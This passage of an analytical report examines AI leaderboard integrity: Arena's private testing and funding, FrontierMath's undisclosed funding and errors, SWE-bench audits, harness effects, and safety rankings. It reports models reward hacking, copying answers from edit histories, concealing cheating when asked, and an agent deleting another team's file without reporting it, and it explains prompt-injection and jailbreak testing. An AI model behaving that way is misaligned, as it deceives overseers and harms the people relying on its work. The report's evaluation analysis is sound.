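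The rules also address the Llama 4 problem. If a developer wants a score before the public can get the model elsewhere, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. Once Arena begins testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test or keep the score out of the ranking.

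By contrast, a developer can withdraw a private version at any time. Arena says it adjusts its ratings so that showing some models more often doesn't bias them, but such an adjustment can't correct for scores that were never published. A buyer who sees a model in first place can't tell whether it was the developer's only attempt or the best of 27. Arena could fix much of this by showing the number of private versions next to each score, even if it kept their results secret.

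### Who pays for Arena

Arena has raised $450 million from investors in under two years. The venture capital firm a16z and the University of California's investment arm led a $100 million round in May 2025, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. It raised another $150 million in January 2026. In October, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million round that valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

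The ranking is free, and Arena earns its money from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells developers and other companies detailed reports on how models perform with Arena's users. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, also list Microsoft as a customer. By June 2026 the service's annualized revenue was $100 million, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay for what they use, The Next Web reports, so a large developer in a dispute with Arena could presumably cut its spending quickly.

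So the companies at the top of the table are also paying the company that compiles it. I know of no evidence that a customer has bought a better rank. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, which would make crude manipulation of the votes risky. The more likely danger is that Arena hesitates to adopt rules its customers would dislike, such as limiting private versions or publishing every score. Arena can fairly answer that developers would test their versions somewhere anyway, and that it at least lets the public take part.

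This conflict of interest matters more now that Arena also ranks models on safety. In October 2026 it launched an alignment ranking, which covers problems such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Arena presented itself as the neutral third party that the world needs for this work, according to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*. OpenAI's models led the preliminary table, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. That order may well be right, but OpenAI is a customer of Arena, so an official who wants to use the table should ask to see the contracts.

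### Simulating the whole market

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial AI market, because nobody can run the real one twice, once with paid private testing and once without. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the senior researchers, also worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

The market has six invented developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each developer's model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and work as an agent. Each of 13 benchmarks gives these abilities different weights, which the developers have to guess from their scores. Each round represents a month, in which developers divide their money between research, safety and product work. Customers choose a model partly by its published scores, but their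 satisfaction depends on its true abilities and on what they need.

After 40 rounds, the researchers compare each benchmark's score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs are closest to that benchmark. The developers, the regulator and the funders follow fixed rules in some runs, while in others AI models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 make their decisions.

In the main experiment, evaluators keep their tests private. In the runs with AI models, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and grew on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It grew on those three because a private test may weight abilities slightly differently from the public one. For example, a model with 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge scores 0.605 on a public medical test that weights reasoning at 35% and knowledge at 65%. If the private version weights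 them equally, the model scores 0.65, although it is no more useful to a doctor.

This is a sensible warning against assuming that secrecy alone makes a test valid, but it isn't evidence that real private tests have the problem. The researchers set the weights of the public and private tests by hand, and in the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. When they started the market with a different set of benchmarks, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never grew in those runs. When they counted only customers who care a lot about safety, the result reversed for four of the 13 benchmarks. Dave and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction about any real market.

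Their experiment on paid testing is closer to Arena's situation, but its evidence is much weaker. In it, developers can pay to submit up to ten versions a round and keep the best score, and paying also gives them early hints about new benchmarks. The researchers ran the experiment only twice with AI models making the decisions. The average gap between score and satisfaction grew both times, by 0.011 and 0.008. The market became less concentrated in those two runs but more concentrated, on average, in 30 runs with fixed rules, and the researchers don't consider either result established.

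Even more runs wouldn't isolate the effect of selective submission, because the experiment also changes developers' budgets, their early access and the evaluator's income. The paper's approximate formula for the benefit of repeated attempts also overestimates that benefit when there are few attempts. For ten versions with an error of 10 points, it gives about 21 points instead of 15. Arena already has far better evidence in the scores of the versions that developers withdrew from the real leaderboard.

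## Tests that a developer funded, edited or ran: FrontierMath, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-3

Arena's customers can choose which of their models to enter, but they don't write the questions. OpenAI has been more directly involved in three well-known tests on which its own models compete. It paid for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and edited SWE-bench, a test of programming. It also argued publicly for a different way of running ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games.

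### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only in time for OpenAI's 20 December announcement of its o3 model, which had a record score on the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out these terms.

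The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, from 20 December, acknowledged OpenAI's "support in creating the benchmark", and a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this the following month. To prevent leaks, contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and Epoch AI had told them not to email problems. Many contributors didn't know that an AI company already had the questions.

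Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post that "we made a mistake" and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for openness. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. One contributor answered that even a written promise would be hard to check. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. Because it had the questions and answers, its researchers could test many small experimental models and keep the changes that raised the score, while a rival had to wait for Epoch AI to test a finished model.

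Besiroglu also mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch AI was still developing that set and had not yet verified OpenAI's claim that o3 scored 25%, though he personally believed it. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose sponsors publicly.

The amount OpenAI paid isn't public. One reader used Epoch AI's job adverts to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI lists a single grant of $8.5 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in April 2025, so OpenAI's commission was probably a modest part of Epoch AI's income. The secrecy and unequal access seem to me more serious than the money.

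### Errors in 42% of the problems

In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of errors in 2% of FrontierMath problems and assumed the true rate was about 10%. On 11 May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a corrected edition, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

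Of the 300 problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, 128 needed correction or removal. If each error caused Epoch AI to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57% on the old edition. GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 50%, may therefore have been much closer to the maximum than it appeared. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected edition, but that their order stayed similar. The errors therefore had little effect on the ranking, but they would have made a legal threshold based on the scores unreliable.

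Secrecy probably delayed the discovery, because Epoch AI can't share the commissioned questions and answers with others unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

### Whether access changed any score

I know of no direct evidence that OpenAI's access raised a score, and there is some evidence against a large effect. The best of that evidence is in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on the rest. FrontierMath's Tier 4 contains its research-level problems.

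| Part of the test | OpenAI had the solutions | Held-out solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The model did better on the familiar problems in the first row and worse in the second, but Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. A model that had memorised the solutions would also have scored far more than 52% on the problems it had seen, or at least given the old answers, including the wrong ones.

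A smaller benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The ten-point gap in Tiers 1 to 3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 25 points to 5 points in the other direction. The held-out problems may also be harder or easier than the others. OpenAI had the text of the held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them.

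Epoch AI could separate the effect of OpenAI's access from differences in problem difficulty by publishing the same comparison for models from Anthropic and Google, which have seen neither group of solutions. If their models also score ten points higher on the problems OpenAI has seen, the gap is probably due to easier problems rather than OpenAI's access. If only OpenAI's models show the gap, there is more reason to suspect that access helped them.

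The errors in the old edition allow a second check. A model trained on the old answer key might repeat its mistaken answers, which a model that works out the problems correctly will rarely reach. Epoch AI could count how often each developer's models gave those answers. Some models would make the same mistake as a problem's author without having seen the key, so the count would be informative only when compared with those for other developers.

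Despite its access, OpenAI did not rank first when the corrected edition came out in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. In September OpenAI reported 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra. The ranking uses 41 of that tier's 43 problems because the other two are public, so a score of 98% means the model solved all but one. The tier is now saturated.

A benchmark can prevent its funder from obtaining the solutions by using problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. This design suits mathematics because a computer can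 check the proofs, but it would be hard to copy for law or medicine.

### SWE-bench and its two replacements

Academic researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. It uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the faulty code and has to write a fix without access to the tests that decide the result. Some of those tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

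Some of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each. It kept 500 and called the result SWE-bench Verified. Developers then used it widely to advertise new models.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting it. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws.

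The most common flaw was that tests required details missing from the task description. In one problem, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the task describes only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which its model found hard. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If no model could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the record.

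OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems (6% of the test) that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. OpenAI gave examples but no rate for each model, so nobody can use its findings to correct the old ranking.

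OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the public part of SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented this test as harder, more diverse and more resistant to contamination. Meta, which has models in the ranking, had bought a 49% stake in Scale AI three months before the test's release. I know of no evidence that Meta influenced the test.

The recommendation lasted about five months. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI ran another audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI's AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

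Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. By the engineers' count, 34.1% of the tasks were broken, so a model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score 65.9%. The leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Some of these passes can be explained by weak tests that accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The model may have gained the remaining 5 points or so by guessing unstated requirements or remembering them.

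A model could also have copied the answers. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models found the solutions in the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### When a ranked company audits the test

OpenAI was well placed to find these faults because it could afford 64 attempts at every problem and several rounds of expert review, and could read its own models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't. Its report on SWE-bench Verified was also partly against its own interest, since it showed that OpenAI had edited a flawed test and that its own model had seen some of the answers.

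But a developer decides which benchmarks to audit and when to publish, and it gains more from discrediting a benchmark on which it trails than one on which it leads. The audit's method can also favour the developer, even if everyone involved is honest. OpenAI chose the 138 problems in the first audit because o3 struggled with them, so the audit was likely to find tests that unfairly reject OpenAI's answers but miss those that unfairly accept them.

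OpenAI names no outside reviewer of either audit. It selected the engineers itself, and in the second audit they saw only tasks that the filter had marked as suspicious. "Not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common verdict on any of those 286 tasks. The filter may have been very accurate, or people who are given only suspicious tasks may tend to find something wrong with them. OpenAI could have tested this by mixing in some of the 445 tasks that the filter passed, without telling the engineers which were which. That would also have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed.

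Artificial Analysis offers some independent support for OpenAI's audit, although the copying it found is a different fault from those in the audit. Anyone who doubts the 30% figure can inspect the tasks, because this part of SWE-bench Pro is public. With FrontierMath, outsiders largely have to trust Epoch AI. An index publisher should welcome fault reports from developers, but its own reviewers should confirm them before it changes a score.

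### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays simple turn-based games without being given the rules or the goal. Its score depends on how efficiently it finishes each level compared with human players, so it loses marks if it needs many more moves than they do.

The ARC Prize Foundation ran every model on the same basic harness. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that this harness made its models forget too much. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings changed, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and summarised old moves (which OpenAI calls compaction) instead of losing them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3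 benchmark* (2026).

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on games that it doesn't publish. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results, shown here with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
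|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Memory made much more difference than reasoning effort. With the adapter, the model scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. The way the adapter handles long games probably explains much of that gain. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it writes for itself, so scores on that harness partly measure how well the model takes notes.

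Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, while the 99.9% did not, and admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

For a ranking of models, I would use 62.7%, because ARC Prize tests other developers' models under those conditions too. OpenAI can fairly object that the standard harness may handicap its models more than others, because they learned to work with their earlier reasoning available and customers use them that way. But giving only OpenAI's models the harness OpenAI prefers would be worse. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the standard harness, while Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims the same model scored 99.95%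 with its software. Nobody seems to have verified this, and the games may not have been the same. If the claim holds up, scores from tailored harnesses would be too close to 100% to rank the leading models.

The higher figure is more useful for other decisions. A buyer who plans to use OpenAI's memory features would want to know that they make the model better and cheaper. An official checking whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability should also look at the best result anyone can get, because users won't restrict themselves to a basic harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with separate labels.

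### Three ways to score a cheat

The choice of scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Because GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, METR (2026) got three very different time horizons for it under different scoring rules.

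| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

In a made-up example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. It scores 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 80% if the tester counts it as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the tester discards the cheated attempts.

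Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may underestimate the model. Discarding cheats assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is probably too generous because a model has more reason to cheat when a task is hard to solve honestly. Discarding cheats also left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

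METR doesn't vouch for any of the three figures. It also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers using the same scoring rule might still get different results.

Counting cheats as failures seems right for a purchasing index, since a customer who asks for working software can't use a program that only fools the tests. The index should also print the cheating rate next to the score, so that buyers can distinguish a capable model that often cheats from a weaker model that never does. For assessing danger, the highest figure also deserves some attention, because finding a way around a test takes skill.

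Testers also have to define cheating before they start. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 FrontierMath problem, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI counted this as a success, and a mathematician who did the same would deserve credit. A model that finds a programming fix in a project's edit history has also looked up the answer, but in that case the tester wanted to know whether the model could write the fix itself.

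### Developers' scores and independent reruns

Self-reported scores, which developers measure and publish for their own models, sometimes differ a lot from the results others get when they repeat the test. OpenAI claimed in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. In April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* and other outlets reported.

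This doesn't show that OpenAI invented its figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or let the model compute for longer. OpenAI's figure may also refer to an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's to a later set of 290. In November 2025, Epoch AI increased the amount of text a model could process on each problem tenfold because models kept running out, so the earlier limit may have lowered some of its previous results. But a reader in December 2024 could not have known how much of the 25% depended on OpenAI's settings.

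According to Epoch AI, settings also explain the ten-point gap between its GPQA Diamond result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 when it checked its SWE-bench Pro set-up using Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the check.

In these three cases, the scores agreed when the tester used the developer's harness and disagreed when the settings differed or were unknown. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that developers who publish surprising scores are more often choosing favourable settings than making up numbers. Scores can also agree when the test itself is faulty. The Center reproduced a SWE-bench Pro score, but OpenAI later judged about 30% of the test's tasks broken.

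A developer can mislead without reporting a false number. xAI's launch charts for Grok 4 included scores from two mathematics competitions that the model took with access to Python, although human contestants work by hand. xAI also graded the model's answers in a third competition itself and explained little about how it did so. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* criticised both choices but accepted that they didn't undermine its overall view of the model.

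Some differences between a developer's score and an index's score are luck. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes three attempts at each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, the Intelligence Index's test of command-line tasks, for a total of 198 attempts under the same conditions for every model. In the worst case, where every attempt is a coin toss, the standard error is about 3.6 points. If a developer ran the same number of attempts, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 5 points. A buyer shouldn't read much into a gap of 3 or 4 points, but luck alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 10. Even then, the buyer would need to compare the harnesses before accusing anyone of exaggeration.

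Independent testers also make mistakes. When Epoch AI ran an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, technical failures persisted on 21 of 290 problems, and it marked all 21 wrong. A later run had no such failures. Epoch AI has tested OpenAI's models through an older software connection called Chat Completions. OpenAI advises testers to avoid it because the newer connection makes it easier to keep a model's reasoning. A low score from an independent tester may therefore be due as much to the connection as to the model.

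Developers can report such problems without controlling the result. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath in July 2025 and recommended a limit on the length of the model's responses. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish its findings. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4. Epoch AI disclosed the payment and the network errors that affected 8 of the 48 problems.

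## Three public safety rankings and who pays for them: AILuminate, FAR.AI and Gray Swan

The organizations that publish or pay for safety rankings have conflicts of interest too. MLCommons, an industry association, grades models made by companies that help write its rules. FAR.AI, a non-profit, depends on donors. Gray Swan sells testing to the developers it ranks. The three also measure different dangers, so funding is only one possible reason for disagreements between their rankings.

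### AILuminate: grades from an industry association

MLCommons is best known for its speed tests of computer hardware. In December 2024 it released version 1.0 of AILuminate, which grades chatbots on how they answer requests for dangerous, illegal or otherwise unwanted help. The requests fall into 12 hazard categories:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
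- weapons of mass destruction, and suicide and self-harm
- hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property
- sexual content, and specialist advice on health, law, money or elections

Version 1.0 of AILuminate has about 24,000 prompts. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official test. MLCommons uses a group of AI models it tuned for the job to check whether each answer breaks the rules.

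If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, the standard error over 12,000 answers is only about 0.09 percentage points. Mistakes by the judges matter much more than chance. If they marked one safe answer in 100 as harmful, a model that gave only safe answers would appear to have a 1% rate of harmful answers, ten times the limit for the top grade.

The other grades depend on a reference system, which MLCommons built from open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). In the last column of this table, the reference system is assumed to give harmful answers to 2% of prompts.

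| Grade | Rate of harmful answers | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | Below 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | Above 6% |

A model with a rate of 2.5% would get a Good. If MLCommons later chose a better reference system with a rate of 1%, the same model would drop to Fair with no change in its behaviour. This lets the grading standard rise as the industry improves, but a purchasing rule that required a Good would become stricter without any official deciding that it should.

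A working group on AI risk and reliability develops AILuminate's rules. When MLCommons announced the group in 2023, the participants included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, along with academics and civic groups. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons when version 1.0 came out, was also a Google engineer. So people from the ranked companies help decide what counts as a harmful answer and help set the boundaries between grades.

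These companies compete with each other, so the association has little reason to favour one of them, but they would all benefit from a test that they can all pass. At launch, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, Google's Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 got a Very Good, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model got a Good, and no model got an Excellent. The only Poor went to OLMo, a research model that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI had not designed with safety in mind. These grades could mean that the test was lenient, or that the companies had worked harder on safety than the institute had.

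The main test is certainly easier than real misuse, because it uses each question once, with no follow-up. In October 2025 MLCommons released a trial version of a separate jailbreak test, on which scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average. The launch grades don't help buyers now, because the developers have replaced the models they covered.

### FAR.AI: the price of defeating a safeguard

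FAR.AI's Security Leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, estimates what it would cost an attacker to defeat a model's safeguards against helping with weapons or cyber attacks. FAR.AI counted an attack as successful only if a single method worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

| Model | Estimated cost of a success | Successes found |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | About $58 | 448 |
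| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | About $278 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Over $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Over $14,200 | 0 |

A price is easier to interpret than a refusal rate. An official can compare $58 with what a teenager or a criminal gang could spend, but it's hard to say how dangerous a model is if it refuses 97% of requests.

The two highest prices are uncertain because FAR.AI never found a successful attack on those models. The $14,200 is what the search cost before it ended, and a longer search would have produced a higher figure. The true average cost of a success could also be lower. If successes came at random and cost $4,700 each on average, a $14,200 search would be expected to find about three, but would find none about one time in 20. Even at $4,700, defeating Claude Fable 5 would cost 17 times as much as defeating Gemini 3.1 Pro.

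FAR.AI warns that the figures assume an attacker with its own software and are only a rough guide to difficulty. They also do not measure whether the answers would have helped someone build a weapon. A model that withstood the attacks has passed a basic check but may still fail against a more determined attacker.

For public safety, the lowest price in the table matters most. If Claude refuses someone, they can try Grok, so making the safest model safer does little for the public while an equally capable model remains cheap to break. An industry average would hide that model's low price.

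FAR.AI showed its findings to all four companies before publication so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. It is a non-profit, but its donors have interests too. They have included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has also funded Epoch AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic's model was one of the two that FAR.AI couldn't break.

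That is weak evidence of bias, though it looks awkward. OpenAI's model did just as well, and a donor's investment can't easily change whether an attack works. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the board of METR and used to work at Google DeepMind, whose model did badly. Few people know how to do this work, and many of them have ties to a developer or another tester.

### Gray Swan: 17 tests from a company that sells testing

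FAR.AI's ranking started with four models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models and covers 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with Nvidia, according to iAfrica. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on new releases and keep the questions private.

Few models have results for every test. The test of safeguards against chemical misuse covers 54 models, and the reward hacking test covers 20. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight. A plain average of each model's results would therefore be misleading, as it would be with Epoch AI's data.

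**Reward hacking** means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring software, although they disavowed such strategies when asked. Anthropic research in August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

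Gray Swan's version uses ordinary office and software tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The final score is the average share of runs in which the model cheated. Scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

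The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so always cheating in one scenario adds four points to a model's score. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 4.1%, so a single scenario could account for nearly all of their score and for the whole gap between them and GPT-6.2 Astra. If Gray Swan had written that scenario differently, the order at the top might have changed. The gap between top and bottom is much more reliable, because Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8% and must have cheated at least once in 16 or more of the 25 scenarios.

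The 0.8% figure does not show how often GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in general. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when Britain's AISI tested them on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model may have more reason to cheat on a hard hacking problem than when tidying a file store.

**Indirect prompt injection** is an attack on an AI agent by someone other than its user. According to the US standards agency NIST, the attacker puts malicious instructions in an email, website or software file that the agent may read. The agent may then follow them, and the user may never notice.

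Gray Swan measures how often at least one of 15 attacks on an agent succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, at 2.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Mistral's complaint about the Future of Life Institute's index applies here too, since a company that downloads an open model can add its own protection. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that a company hosting such a model itself wants to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in", according to iAfrica. That is a reasonable answer, because the company needs to know about a bad score before it can decide to add protection.

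### How the order changes with the hazard

The leading companies rank differently on the two hazards. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places on reward hacking, so no Google model placed higher than eighth. On prompt injection, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon came first and second, with Anthropic's models close behind. Gray Swan produces a third ranking from competitions in which members of the public attack unnamed models.

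| Test | What Gray Swan counts | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Runs in which the agent cheated | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Agents compromised within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |
| Public competition, November 2026 | Successful attempts | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% |

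A single safety number would hide this from buyers, who need to know it. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers should worry most about prompt injection and might well choose Gemini 4 Argon. A software team that lets an agent work unsupervised overnight should worry more about cheating, so it has a reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra. For a regulator concerned with weapons, Gray Swan's misuse tests matter more than tests of prompt injection or cheating.

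Company grades have a similar problem, since one company's models can differ widely on a single hazard. On reward hacking, Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Averaging the hazards would also give some tests more influence than others for no good reason. Gray Swan allows 15 attacks in the prompt-injection test, but reports its chemical and biological misuse results for a single attempt. If each of the 15 attacks had the same independent chance of success, the worst model's 94.3% rate would mean about 17% per attack, and the best model's 2.3% would mean about 0.16%. Reporting the rate per attack would therefore shrink the gap between them from 92 points to about 17. Prompt injection would then have less than a fifth of its current influence on a plain average, although the agents would be just as vulnerable.

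Even two tests of the same hazard can appear to conflict when they measure different kinds of failure. FAR.AI found no way to defeat GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, but Gray Swan reports that attacks on a later model, GPT-6.2 Sol, succeeded 2.3% of the time for chemical weapons and 3.3% for biological ones. FAR.AI required a method to work on most requests in a field, while Gray Swan measures the chance that one attempt succeeds. A model that occasionally fails could therefore get a perfect result on FAR.AI's test. An average of the two results would not measure either kind of failure.

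### Kolter, OpenAI and Nvidia

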